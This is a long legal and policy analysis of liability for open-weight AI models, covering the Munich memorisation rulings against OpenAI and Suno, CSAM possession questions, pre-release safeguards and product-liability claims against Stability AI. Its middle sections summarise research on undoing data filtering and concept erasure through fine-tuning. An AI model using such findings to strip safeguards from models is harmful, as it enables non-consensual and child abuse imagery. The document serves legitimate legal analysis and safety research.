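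The court held that memorising the lyrics was itself a reproduction, and that printing them in an answer was another. OpenAI relied on the EU's exception for *text and data mining*, which lets people copy lawfully accessible works for computer analysis. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court accepted that the exception covers copying done to assemble training data, but not that it covers lyrics that stay in the finished model, because keeping a text is not analysing it. The court ordered OpenAI to stop storing the lyrics on any infrastructure in Germany, according to *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. OpenAI's appeal is pending.

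On 31 July 2026 the same court applied this reasoning to weaker evidence. GEMA had sued Suno, which runs a hosted music generator, over six musical works, including "Rasputin" and "Daddy Cool". According to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case*, GEMA's staff and lawyers entered each song's lyrics, title and a musical style, but nothing about its melody or harmony. They had to enter the same prompt 176 times to get the disputed result for one song, 124 times for another, and between 4 and 14 times for each of the others. The judges compared the music themselves, without an expert, and did not require an exact match.

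Suno argued that its weights held only general statistical patterns. The court answered that a work can be fixed in probability values, and compared the model to an MP3 or JPEG file, which also discards detail but still contains the song or picture. Suno kept the model on servers in Germany, so the reproduction took place there. The court ordered Suno to stop storing the works in the model and to stop offering that model in Germany, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The judgment is not final.

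German copyright owners have a specific right to make a work available to people at a time those people choose. The court held that Suno had not infringed this right, because a user who may need 176 prompts to get the song can't choose when to get it. But it found that Suno had infringed a more general right of communication to the public by providing the model. Neither Munich case involved weights that the public could download. A publisher of Llama 3.1 70B would find it hard to use Suno's argument about timing, at least for *Harry Potter*, because a user can get that book from the model whenever they like.

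### How far the courts disagree

The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) overstates the conflict between the Suno decision and the Getty judgment by calling it a direct contradiction. Smith was deciding whether a model that stores no copies can still be an infringing copy, whereas the Munich judges had evidence that particular models reproduced particular songs. Stable Diffusion may well contain none of Getty's photographs while GPT-4 contains the lyrics of nine songs. The Munich court itself accepted in *Suno* that some models do not memorise their training data.

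The disagreement about principle remains. Smith treated learned patterns as the opposite of a stored copy, but a memorised song is also a learned pattern. Her description of the weights would have been harder to defend if Getty had proved that Stable Diffusion reproduced one of its photographs on request. On the other side, Pinsent Masons reports that some copyright experts think a model holds only scattered information, which it puts together when prompted. The same could be said of an MP3 file, which is no use without a player. A better objection to the comparison is that an MP3 plays the same song every time, while Suno's model sometimes needed more than a hundred attempts and a copy of the lyrics. This objection has much less force against the lyrics in GPT-4.

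The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), could settle the matter for Germany, but its first generative AI case may not. The Hungarian publisher Like Company is suing Google over its chatbot Gemini. Rijo (2026) notes in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that the publisher relies on a special right for press publishers and makes no copyright claim. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, the court's adviser, recommended that it decline to answer the questions about training because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He added that the text and data mining exception generally permits training on protected works, according to the CJEU's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026).

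That general view helps developers, but it does not clearly contradict the Munich ruling, which objected to works that remain in the model after training. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, also calls some of his views on the hypothetical questions provisional. His opinion does not bind the Court of Justice, which has yet to give judgment. The Munich judges refused Suno's request to refer its case to that court, so the next German answer will probably come from the appeal in *GEMA v. OpenAI*.

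### What US courts may decide

Besides claiming inducement, the artists in *Andersen v. Stability AI* argue that Stable Diffusion is itself an infringing copy, and that Stability distributes their pictures whenever it distributes the model. In August 2024 Judge Orrick let both theories proceed. He did not think, at that stage, that they failed because the model might contain the pictures only as mathematical representations. The artists will still have to prove that their pictures are in the model. Carlini and colleagues found only a small number of near-copies, which suggests that this will be difficult for most of the artists.

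Another judge was much less receptive in *Kadrey v. Meta*, calling it "nonsensical" in November 2023 to treat the LLaMA models as adaptations of the authors' books. He was considering the models as a whole, though, and had no evidence that anyone could extract a particular book.

The Copyright Act defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, either directly or with a machine. A disk holding Llama 3.1 70B fits that definition fairly well for *Harry Potter*, but poorly for a book that the model can only summarise. Lemley and Cooper predict that US courts will take this practical approach and find a copy only where the work is easy to extract. They consider this result unsatisfying as policy, but the most likely one under current law. Lemley used to represent defendants in *Andersen* and *Kadrey*, but the test he and Cooper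 predict could still count against Meta where a work is easy to extract from its models.

A US developer could also admit that its model contains a copy and argue *fair use*, the defence that permits some unlicensed copying. Meta won on fair use in June 2025, but nobody there had shown outputs substantially similar to the authors' books. The Munich court, which applied US law to Suno's training in America, rejected the defence because GEMA had produced such outputs. A US judge need not follow a German court on US law, but the distinction is sensible and would count against a developer whose model reproduces a novel when prompted.

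### What this means for the developer and the host

Suppose A's image model has memorised 50 pictures out of several hundred million. Under the test that Lemley and Cooper expect, A would be at risk only from the owners of those 50 pictures, and only if the pictures are easy to extract. If A lost, US damages could range from $37,500 at the minimum rate to $7.5 million at the maximum of $150,000 a work. Under the English ruling as it stands, A would be safe from an argument like Getty's, but an owner who could prove that the model stores their picture could bring a new case. In Germany, each of the 50 owners could seek a court order to stop A from offering the model there.

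An order of that kind would be harder on A than on Suno, which can retrain its model or block the offending prompts. A cannot recall earlier downloads, and it cannot simply remove one picture from the file, because the model uses the same weights to generate everything else.

B's position depends on what it uploads. A fully retrained version of A's model probably retains much of what the original memorised. A LoRA adapter leaves out the original weights, so B would not be distributing A's 50 pictures. But if B trained the adapter repeatedly on 20 stills from a cartoon, the adapter may have memorised them, and B would struggle to argue that this was an accidental result of training on a very large dataset.

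C stores A's file along with many altered versions of it. US courts generally hold a company directly liable only if it took some deliberate step to make or distribute the copy, so a host that stores uploads automatically has a reasonable defence. The safe harbour for hosts may also protect it. But if a takedown notice claimed that a popular base model contains one photograph, C would have to delete a file that thousands of lawful users want or risk losing the safe harbour. C couldn't check the claim quickly, since the model might produce the photograph only after a hundred attempts. A host with servers in Germany has more reason to worry, because the Munich court treated storage there as reproduction, though C, unlike Suno, can say that somebody else supplied the file.

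### Could a model trained on abuse images be illegal to possess?

Possessing CSAM is a crime, so a finding that some weights contain it would put everyone who had downloaded them at risk of prosecution. This is plausible because LAION-5B, the dataset behind early versions of Stable Diffusion, included links to child sexual abuse images. The copyright rulings do not apply to criminal law, but they suggest what the arguments would be.

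US federal law defines a visual depiction to include stored data "capable of conversion into a visual image". A prosecutor could argue that this covers a model that has memorised a photograph of abuse and will reproduce it on request. But read literally, the phrase would also cover any image model able to draw such a scene, even one whose developer had removed every abuse image from the training data. Courts usually read criminal statutes narrowly, and they would need to distinguish a stored picture from the ability to draw one. The test of whether someone can easily extract a particular image would distinguish the two reasonably well.

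On this approach, training on abuse images would not by itself make a model illegal to possess. Smith's reasoning in *Getty* also suggests that, although a developer may commit an offence by collecting the images, the weights are not contraband if they contain none of them. Possession offences also generally require knowledge. Someone who downloads a popular model with no idea that it has memorised an abuse image would have a good defence, but A or C would have a much weaker one after receiving credible evidence of it. Such evidence will be rare, because the obvious way to prove that a model can reproduce an abuse image is to make it do so, which is normally also a crime.

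## What can a developer do before release to prevent misuse?

A's liability may depend on what it could have done before it published the weights. In a design-defect or negligence claim, F may have to name a safer design or a precaution that A could reasonably have adopted. A prosecutor has to prove A's state of mind, and a decision to skip a cheap, well-known precaution can be evidence of it. An Arkansas law of April 2025, which Kamachee and colleagues discuss, lets the state sue a developer that lacked "reasonable safeguards" if somebody uses its image generator to make a deepfake.

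Separate filters and licence terms achieve little with open weights. A safeguard is more likely to last if A builds it into the weights, by controlling what the model learns or by altering the model after training. A can also test how easily others could undo its safeguards, and it can delay full release while it watches how people use a hosted version.

### Leaving material out of the training data

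A model trained without images of nudity should be bad at generating them, so developers use software to find and delete unwanted material in their training data. The best evidence that this can make a lasting difference comes from language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, some on data without biology texts that might help somebody make a weapon. They searched for suspicious keywords, and in one version a small classifier then checked some of the flagged documents so that fewer harmless ones were deleted. The strictest version deleted between 8% and 9% of the documents. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that training did, and the filtered models did about as well as the others on general tests.

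The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the material removed from their training data. At each step of this fine-tuning, the software shows the model a small batch of examples and adjusts its weights. The filtered models showed substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps, while safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred.

That is a big improvement, but 10,000 steps are not expensive. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing this safeguard would cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker already had suitable texts. The paper's own experiment used models that predict protein sequences. Filtering out viral proteins made the models worse at tasks involving viruses and left their other abilities largely intact. Fine-tuning on the missing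 sequences restored the lost performance, and the computing cost only about $80 even for the largest model.

O'Brien and colleagues accept that computing is cheap but suggest that good data may be the real obstacle. The collection of biology texts and test questions they used had cost its makers more than $200,000. Their argument is reasonable for weapons, because the relevant knowledge is scarce and takes experts to assemble. It is much less reassuring for fake nudes, since sexual pictures are plentiful and anyone can collect them.

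Filtering training data more precisely may help. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and parts of words instead of whole documents. They targeted medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model was about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power, compared with about one-thirtieth when they removed whole documents. Filtering had a greater effect on larger models, and the filtered models were ten times more resistant to hostile fine-tuning than models treated with a leading method of removing knowledge after training.

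A language model trained on well-filtered data can still use information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models answered questions about dangerous biology well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Filtering also seems to work better for precise knowledge than for general tendencies such as abusive language, and it isn't obvious whether the ability to draw a naked body is more like precise knowledge or a general tendency.

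### Filtering pictures of children

Image models are harder to restrict because they can combine concepts that appear separately in their training data. Even if a developer deletes every abuse image, the model may still be able to produce one if the data includes both children and adult nudity. Child-safety organisations therefore recommend removing pictures of children from any dataset that contains adult sexual content. Companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations.

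Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested whether removing images of children from training data prevents a model from generating abuse images. Generating such images would have been a crime, so they used images of children wearing glasses as a substitute, which also require the model to combine two concepts. The best of more than 20 automated detection methods found 94% of the images of children, which would leave millions in a dataset of billions.

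They then trained models on filtered data and asked people to judge the results. A user needed at most 12 prompts to get a child wearing glasses with high probability, although the children looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered models. A filter can make each prompt less likely to succeed and still offer little protection, because users can try again. If each attempt works with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. With a 20% success rate, at least one of 12 attempts succeeds 93% of the time. Fine-tuning on ordinary pictures of children removed most of the remaining difficulty.

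Creţu and colleagues tested what a perfect training-data filter would achieve by using a Pokémon character that Stable Diffusion 1.4 could not have seen, because it first appeared after the model's release. No prompt produced the character. After they fine-tuned the model on 200 pictures of it, 87 of 100 attempts showed the character wearing glasses. They conclude that filtering gives "no protection to open-weight models".

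Their results also show that filtering can make a model less useful to lawful users. Some filtered models had more difficulty drawing playgrounds, and drew older women when asked for a mother. Removing all people from the training data would be safer. Users could not prompt an earlier model trained that way to draw anybody, but few people want an image generator that cannot draw people.

### What happened when Stability AI filtered nudity

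Stable Diffusion's history offers some evidence about real users. After the weakly filtered 1.x versions, Stability AI removed adult content from the training data for 2.x. It did not disclose what it did for the next generation, SDXL. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai for three sexual terms under each generation's tag and counted the modified models that users had uploaded and tagged as sexual.

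| Generation | First release | Search hits for sexual content | Models tagged as sexual | Sexual models for every 100 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x | August 2022 | more than 179,000 | 37,075 | 49 |
| 2.x | November 2022 | 128 | 186 | 20 |
| SDXL | July 2023 | 300,000 or more | 19,015 | 69 |

Civitai displays no more than 100,000 results for a search, so the totals for 1.x and SDXL are minimums.

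Filtering may explain only part of this difference. The last column implies that users had uploaded roughly 76,000 non-sexual models based on 1.x and only about 930 based on 2.x, so 2.x was also about 80 times less popular for ordinary purposes. Sexual models based on 2.x were about 200 times rarer than those based on 1.x, or about two and a half times rarer after allowing for 2.x's general unpopularity.

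This adjustment may give filtering too little credit, since filtering could itself have made 2.x unpopular. One Reddit user wrote that people had abandoned the model because it couldn't generate sexual content. But others complained that it was also poor at celebrities and artists, and Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the model's architecture or its users' tastes may have contributed. SDXL is weak evidence on the other side, because Kamachee and colleagues think Stability went back to training on sexual content but infer this partly from how people used the model, which is what the comparison is supposed to explain.

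The counts also measure sexual content in general, much of which shows fictional characters or nobody in particular. Kamachee and colleagues assume that people favour the same models for NCII as for lawful sexual pictures, which is plausible but has not been shown.

Filtering training data does not always prevent misuse. Alibaba says it used a scoring system to filter inappropriate content from all the training data for Wan 2.x, its family of open video models. But when Kamachee and colleagues searched Reddit forums for ten popular video models, Wan accounted for 40% of the hits in sexual forums, compared with 16% in general ones. Alibaba's technical report describes the filtering in one sentence, and the company did not answer the researchers' questions. Alibaba may have set the filter too loosely, or users may have restored what it removed. A court would need Alibaba's records to tell which,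 and any developer that wants credit for filtering should expect to have to produce similar records.

The Stable Diffusion figures can be reconciled with the experiments by Creţu and colleagues. Creţu and colleagues asked whether a motivated abuser could get past the filter, and they consider an open model secure only if adapting it takes about as much effort as training a new one. Kamachee and colleagues looked at what large numbers of people did. Many users may prefer a model that already does what they want to one they have to adapt. Negligence law doesn't usually require a precaution to work every time, so a filter that deterred casual users could still be one that a reasonable developer would adopt.

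Filtering was also available early. OpenAI had used it for DALL-E 2, which came out four months before the first Stable Diffusion, and Stability used it in November 2022. It would therefore be hard for Stability to argue that developers didn't know how to filter. It could argue more convincingly that filtering makes a model worse at generating lawful nudes and, judging by what happened to Stable Diffusion 2.x, can drive users away.

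### Removing an ability after training

Training a large model again from scratch is expensive, so developers would like to remove unwanted abilities from a finished one. This is called *unlearning*, or *concept erasure* in image models. In a simple version, the developer fine-tunes the model until prompts for a certain subject no longer produce it. But the model may still hold most of what it needs to draw the subject, and a little more training can restore the ability. In one test in *GIFT* (Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues, 2025), a model whose developers had "erased" Van Gogh's style regained it within 100 training steps.

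Someone who retrains a model may undo its safeguard unintentionally. *Erased but Recoverable* (Li, Xiong et al., 2026) shows that ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated subjects can weaken or reverse an erasure. B could therefore train A's model on watercolours and upload it without knowing that A's safeguard no longer worked. The paper proposes a more persistent method, which makes the erasure outside the parts of the model that later fine-tuning tends to preserve.

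Other researchers try to make a model difficult to retrain on harmful content. One method, GIFT, alternates between training the model on harmless pictures, so that it keeps its normal abilities, and training it to perform badly on harmful ones. The second kind of training also scrambles the model's internal response to harmful pictures into random noise, leaving less for an attacker to recover. Kamachee and colleagues report that a model treated this way withstood up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual content and could still learn from harmless images.

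This is encouraging, though the experiment was small. Abdalla and colleagues used an old model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, and 40 sexual images, split between the defence and the attack. GIFT preserved the quality of the model's ordinary pictures but allowed some relearning. A rival method blocked relearning more completely but damaged those pictures.

Independent tests of such methods have generally been disappointing. Casper and colleagues note that inventors often report resistance to thousands of examples or more, but the best methods last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. Combining methods helps somewhat. O'Brien and colleagues added an unlearning technique to their filtered language models and found that it stopped the models from using dangerous information supplied in a prompt. An attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information still defeated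 every combination they tried.

On this evidence, F would struggle to show that A should have made its weights impossible to misuse, because nobody knows how to do that. She would have a better case that A should have used a method that made misuse somewhat harder, if one existed when A released the model. GIFT dates from July 2025, so it is not evidence of what Stability should have done in 2022.

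### Testing the model as an abuser would use it

An open model that behaves well in its developer's tests may behave badly after someone else modifies it. Casper and colleagues therefore argue that developers should try fine-tuning their own models for harmful purposes before release to see how harmful they can become. A basic test is cheap, since an attack may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Thorough testing is harder because attackers can vary the data, the training method and many other settings, and developers have no agreed standard for which combinations to try.

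OpenAI published a separate paper on such tests for gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues found no reports of these tests for the other 15 prominent open models they checked, including Stable Diffusion, FLUX and Wan.

Testing for adult nudity is much easier than testing for CSAM, which is usually a crime to generate even in a test. For CSAM, a developer has to rely on substitutes, such as images of a child wearing glasses, and nobody can be sure how well the results carry over.

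Testing also creates evidence. If A finds that its model is easy to turn into a nudification tool and publishes it unchanged, the test report will be very useful to F's lawyers. Choosing not to test for this reason would be a poor defence in a negligence case, which depends on what A should have foreseen as well as what it knew. It could, however, help A where a prosecutor must prove actual knowledge.

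### Releasing in stages

Before publishing the weights, a developer can test the model with a small group, then offer it as a hosted service, and perhaps let customers fine-tune it on the developer's own servers. At each stage, the developer can see what people try to do with the model, and add safeguards or change its plans while it still controls every copy.

Running a service takes money and staff, which a university group or small company may not have. Staging also reveals less misuse than it otherwise would, because an abuser who expects the weights to follow can wait for them. The developer also has to test for the relevant kinds of misuse. Stability ran a beta test before it released Stable Diffusion 1.0, but Kamachee and colleagues found no report that it had tested for NCII.

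### What video developers disclose

Kamachee and colleagues compared the licences of the ten video models, read the technical reports, and wrote to all the developers. Only the developers of CogVideoX replied, with a short email.

| Precaution | Developers that mention it | What they disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering sexual training data | 2 of 10 | One sentence on Wan; an email about CogVideoX that did not specify the procedure |
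| Unlearning or resistance to retraining | 0 of 10 | Nothing |
| Testing for sexual content | 2 of 10 | At least a paragraph on Cosmos; the same email about CogVideoX |
| Testing after hostile fine-tuning | 0 of 10 | Nothing |
| Staged release | 0 of 10 | Nothing |
| Licence term against NCII | 5 of 10 | From one sentence to two sections |

Developers mention licence terms more than any other precaution, though these are the cheapest and probably the least effective. They may have taken other precautions without disclosing them. Kamachee and colleagues looked only at material in English, and several of the developers are Chinese. Companies also have reasons to say little, since a detailed account of their safeguards gives critics and claimants something to attack. In a lawsuit, however, a US court could order a developer to hand over its internal records.

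### Is it too late to bother?

Developers can object that Stable Diffusion 1.x and Wan 2.x are already on many computers. If A spent money on a safer model, they can argue, people who want to make fake nudes would use one of those instead, and A would have made its own model worse without protecting anyone.

Kamachee and colleagues respond to this "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument that small obstacles reduce abuse even when determined people can get around them. They cite research on online piracy in which removing links to pirated content from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%, although the pirated copies were still online. Many people who make fake nudes are teenagers with little technical skill, who may give up sooner than a determined adult. Early releases also influence what comes later, because hobbyists build tools and communities around whichever model they adopt first.

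The comparison with piracy is helpful but incomplete, because everyone who wants a pirated film has to find it, whereas only one person has to undo a model's safeguards. Once B has trained and uploaded an adapter, anyone can download it, and D can use it in an app that a 14-year-old can use. The extra effort falls on B and D, the people most willing to make it. Safeguards in the weights will therefore do more good if hosts also remove adapters made for abuse.

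The history of Stable Diffusion also doesn't show that a safer model reduces the total amount of abuse. Many users who disliked 2.x kept using 1.x. The filter may have kept people from making many fake nudes with 2.x without reducing the total by much.

The objection is still weaker than it looks, because old models do not remain good substitutes for new ones. An image model from 2022 is little help to someone who wants to make a convincing video. If the next generation of open video models were harder to misuse, abusers would be left with increasingly dated tools, at least until another developer released a comparable model without safeguards. The objection also doesn't apply to a developer that releases the first powerful model of its kind. When Stability released Stable Diffusion in August 2022, there was no equally good open model that people could have used instead.

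## Can released weights be a defective product, or their release negligent?

In *Doe v. X.AI*, a federal lawsuit in California, three teenagers from Tennessee are suing Stability AI over sexual images that somebody made of them with a phone app. The company's decision to filter nudity out of its training data, and its alleged decision to stop, are both at issue. The claims include *product liability* (the law on injuries from defective products), negligence, and *public nuisance* (serious interference with a right that everyone shares). These claims arise mainly under state law, which varies by state, and US judges have yet to decide how it applies to a publisher of open weights.

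### The case against Stability AI

The three teenagers, two of whom are still minors, at first sued only xAI. Lieff Cabraser's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on their behalf on 16 March, alleged that xAI had promoted Grok's ability to make "spicy" pictures, left out precautions that its competitors took, and licensed its technology to companies that sold apps. In July, the three amended the complaint to add Stability as a defendant, and two new plaintiffs, from Wyoming and Wisconsin, joined with allegations about Grok.

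The plaintiffs allege that the app on the offender's phone "relied on Stability AI's image-producing tools", according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026). But in March, Lieff Cabraser (2026) had described the proposed class as people whose pictures Grok had altered. Both accounts could be true, since an app can use more than one company's model, but Stability will presumably ask which model made each picture.

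The plaintiffs also allege that Stability released Stable Diffusion 1.0 with open weights despite knowing that its training data included CSAM, according to CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands*. The data came from LAION-5B, a set of links to more than five billion captioned web pictures gathered by a German non-profit. Stanford researchers confirmed in 2023 that more than a thousand of the links led to abuse images. Their study supports the allegation about the data but is weak evidence of what Stability knew, because it came out more than a year after the release. A thousand or so pictures among billions also probably explain little of the model's ability to generate such images, since it could combine what it learned from LAION-5B's many pictures of adult nudity and ordinary pictures of children.

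Stability introduced stronger safeguards in version 2.0. The plaintiffs' more damaging allegation is that it removed them from the next release because users called the restrictions "prude" and "unpopular". If internal documents confirm this, Stability could hardly argue that a safer model was impossible. The public evidence is less conclusive because Stability has not disclosed how it trained the next generation, SDXL.

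Stability told NPR that any suggestion that safety is not a top priority was "categorically wrong". In a fuller statement, published in Radio Big Boy's *Woman Claims Stepdad Used AI To Turn Photos Of Her* (2026), it said that its usage policy prohibits CSAM and that it has put "robust safeguards" in place since taking over development of Stable Diffusion in late 2022. That date could help Stability distance itself from version 1.0, which came out that August and which others had helped develop, but not from SDXL, which came out in July 2023.

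The plaintiffs want at least $150,000 per victim for each violation and changes to how the companies design their products. Part of the suit rests on federal statutes about abuse images and trafficking, which raise separate questions. According to Lieff Cabraser, the proposed class against Stability covers everyone in the US whose real pictures, taken when they were minors, were put through an app built on its models to produce sexual content.

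The litigation is at an early stage. In late August, two law firms were still asking to lead it (O'Brien, 2026, *Two firms take on AI-generated child sexual abuse material*), and by early December there was no reported ruling on the claims against Stability. A September ruling against xAI, covered in Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*, appears to belong to a separate case that a group of women brought over deepfakes of themselves.

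### Is a file of numbers a product?

Product liability developed around physical things such as cars and power tools, and American courts have usually not applied it to services or ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms and became so ill that they needed liver transplants. The federal appeals court for the western states held that the book's contents were not a product. Courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, but the judges in *Winter* thought a chart was like a compass, while the encyclopedia was like a book about how to use one. They added that software that fails to work as its maker designed it to might also be a product.

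Weights are more like the chart. Nobody reads them for their ideas, and people run them to get a result.

The best-known AI decision also favours claimants. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother alleged that a chatbot had contributed to her 14-year-old son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than ideas the chatbot expressed. The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury or appeals court considered the point.

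The question is unsettled, according to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* by the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan. In 2023, a federal judge in California treated some features of social media platforms as products. A California state judge hearing similar claims that year held that the platforms were not products, but let the negligence claims continue. In 2025, a Missouri appeals court treated the Lyft ride-hailing app as a product.

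Even if weights are a product, product liability covers only those who sell or distribute products commercially. Giving a product away to promote a business also counts. Ramakrishnan thinks that a company that opens its weights for commercial advantage is arguably a commercial distributor, and that one with no such motive almost certainly is not. Stability is a business that sells licences, so it would struggle to avoid liability on this ground. A university laboratory, or B, who uploads adapters as a hobby, would have a much better chance.

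In one respect, open weights fit product liability better than Grok does. A hosted model like Grok changes all the time and looks rather like a service, while A's file is complete when it leaves A's control on a known date and is the same for everyone who downloads it.

### What would make the design defective?

The *consumer-expectation test* treats a product as defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. This test is awkward for F because a model that makes a fake nude on request is doing what its user wants. For much the same reason, courts have usually rejected claims that a working gun is defective because a criminal fired it. F could argue that ordinary people don't expect a general image generator to make fake nudes of schoolchildren, but several years of news about nudification apps have made this harder to argue than it was in 2022.

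She has more to argue under the *risk-utility test*, which compares the design's risks with its benefits. California's standard jury instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, first requires the claimant to prove that the design was a substantial factor in causing harm. The defendant must then prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. Jurors consider how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible when the defendant made the product, and that design's cost and disadvantages. In many other states, the claimant must prove that a reasonable alternative design existed.

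The original complaint against xAI lists eleven precautions as industry standards, and more than half are of little use to A because they require someone to be running the model. These are screening prompts, screening finished pictures, giving the model hidden instructions, comparing its output with known abuse images, reporting offenders, and taking images down. Watermarks may help someone trace a picture, but only after it exists, and a policy against abuse depends on users obeying it. The three precautions left to A are filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, and hiring testers to attack it before release.

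Filtering is the most promising of these for F, because Stability released a filtered model. If Stability objected that filtering lost it users, F would reply that the filter was meant to stop some of those users.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the filter's effectiveness. Suppose people would use A's unfiltered model to make fake nudes of 2,000 victims over its lifetime, and a court values the average injury at $20,000, for a total harm of $40 million. Filtering would cost A $1 million. Lawful users would also lose $7 million in benefits, because the model could no longer draw nudes for art students and would be worse at drawing bodies in general. The full cost of filtering is therefore $8 million.

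| Share of misuse that filtering prevents | Victims spared | Harm avoided | Cost of filtering | Is the unfiltered design defective? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | $2 million | $8 million | Probably not |
| 20% | 400 | $8 million | $8 million | Evenly balanced |
| 60% | 1,200 | $24 million | $8 million | Probably |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth for a real model, and filtering probably prevents a smaller share of misuse by determined abusers than by casual users. Some people the filter stops will also switch to an older model. If filtering prevents 60% of the misuse of A's model but five in six of the users it stops switch to Stable Diffusion 1.x, it spares only 10% of the victims. That benefit is worth $4 million, which is less than the filter costs.

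With evidence this uncertain, the burden of proof could decide the case. A might lose in California because it can't show that the benefits of leaving nudity in outweighed the risks, and win in another state because F can't show the opposite. Real jurors also won't have figures like these. Some may refuse to weigh the abuse of children against better life drawings, and A's lawyers would have to consider that when deciding whether to settle.

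### Apps, adapters and missing filters

A will probably argue that it supplied only a component. Under the *component-parts rule*, the supplier of a sound part is not liable just because someone else builds it into a dangerous product. For example, a steelmaker is not responsible for a badly designed crane made from its steel. The supplier can be liable if the part was defective, or if the supplier was substantially involved in integrating it into the finished product and this made the product defective.

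D's nudification app is the finished product, and A's model is a component of it. If A only published the weights, F has to show that the model itself was defective, which again means arguing about its design. A developer that helps its business customers is more exposed to liability. In *Garcia*, the judge also let the mother pursue Google as a component supplier, because she alleged that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the chatbot app. F could make a similar argument if A's engineers helped D tune the model for its app.

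Product liability also generally requires that the product reached the user without substantial change. The original complaint alleged this about Grok, which xAI controlled throughout. This is harder to allege about an app based on Stable Diffusion, since somebody may have retrained the model, added adapters or removed the filter. The teenagers will need to find out what the app's makers did to the model.

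States disagree about whether a manufacturer is liable when a change it could foresee makes its product dangerous. Tennessee, where the three teenagers live, has a statute that excuses a manufacturer if an *unforeseeable* alteration made its product unreasonably dangerous. If that law applies, Stability would struggle to argue that fine-tuning was unforeseeable, because it is one of the main reasons for publishing weights.

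New York has been more favorable to manufacturers. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker's hand was badly injured inside the machine. The state's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable, even if it could have foreseen the change. But in *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), the same court let a worker's claim over a forklift continue because there was evidence that the manufacturer had purposely made the forklift usable without its overhead guard.

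The removable filter in Stable Diffusion 1.0 resembles the forklift's guard. A model trained without nude images is closer to the moulding machine, because someone has to collect images and retrain it before it will produce what the developer tried to prevent. Under New York's approach, that extra work may be enough to protect A.

### Does the user's crime break the chain?

E committed the crime, and courts often hold that a deliberate crime by someone else cuts off an earlier defendant's liability. But the crime does not excuse the defendant if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. Ramakrishnan cites a 2008 decision in which Florida's supreme court recognised that a laboratory holding anthrax had a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill. F's claim has the same structure, since she says A should have filtered its data because of the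 risk of sexual fakes.

Some courts have applied similar reasoning to software. In *Maynard v. Snapchat* (2022), a driver allegedly went over 100 miles an hour while using a feature that displayed her speed on pictures, and crashed into another car. Georgia's supreme court held that a manufacturer's duty to choose a reasonably safe design can cover risks from someone else's intentional misuse. The comparison only partly helps F, because the injured man argued that the speed feature encouraged fast driving, whereas a general image model doesn't encourage anyone to digitally undress a classmate.

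Gun cases are more helpful to A. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), relatives of people killed with handguns argued that the manufacturers had marketed their guns carelessly and so fed an illegal market. New York's highest court held that the manufacturers owed the victims no duty, largely because they were far removed from the criminals and had little power to control them. A has even less contact with E, who may have downloaded a stranger's copy of the model. F's best answer is that her complaint is about what A put in the file while it still had complete control, not about A's failure to supervise E.

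Misuse has also become easier to foresee. In August 2024 San Francisco sued the operators of several nudification sites. The San Francisco City Attorney's *Complaint* (2024) alleges that they exploited open-source image models and had received more than 200 million visits in six months. A developer that releases a similar model now would find it very difficult to argue that such misuse was unforeseeable. Stability could have argued this more plausibly in August 2022, although OpenAI's precautions with DALL-E 2 suggest that the risk was already known.

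### Negligence without a product

F can sue A for negligence even if weights are not a product and A released them for free, but only if A owed her a duty to avoid the kind of harm she suffered.

F's first difficulty is that the general duty of care applies to conduct that creates a risk of physical harm, whereas her injuries are distress, humiliation and damage to her reputation. Courts restrict negligence claims for purely emotional harm, partly because one careless act can upset a very large number of people. In California she would usually need a duty that A had taken on, that the law imposed, or that arose from a relationship between them, and A has never heard of her.

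The plaintiffs suing xAI try to address this problem in their complaint by calling themselves "direct victims", because xAI's technology took in their photographs and altered them. Stability can say that its servers never received a photograph of anyone, so the three teenagers would have to argue that it doesn't matter whose computer the model was on.

Ramakrishnan proposes that courts extend the duty to emotional and economic injury when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. The proposal addresses various AI harms and could apply to fake images of children, since a human artist who made the same picture to order would often commit a crime. This would change the law, though, and A could object that a tool following E's instructions is not much like a person who chooses to help.

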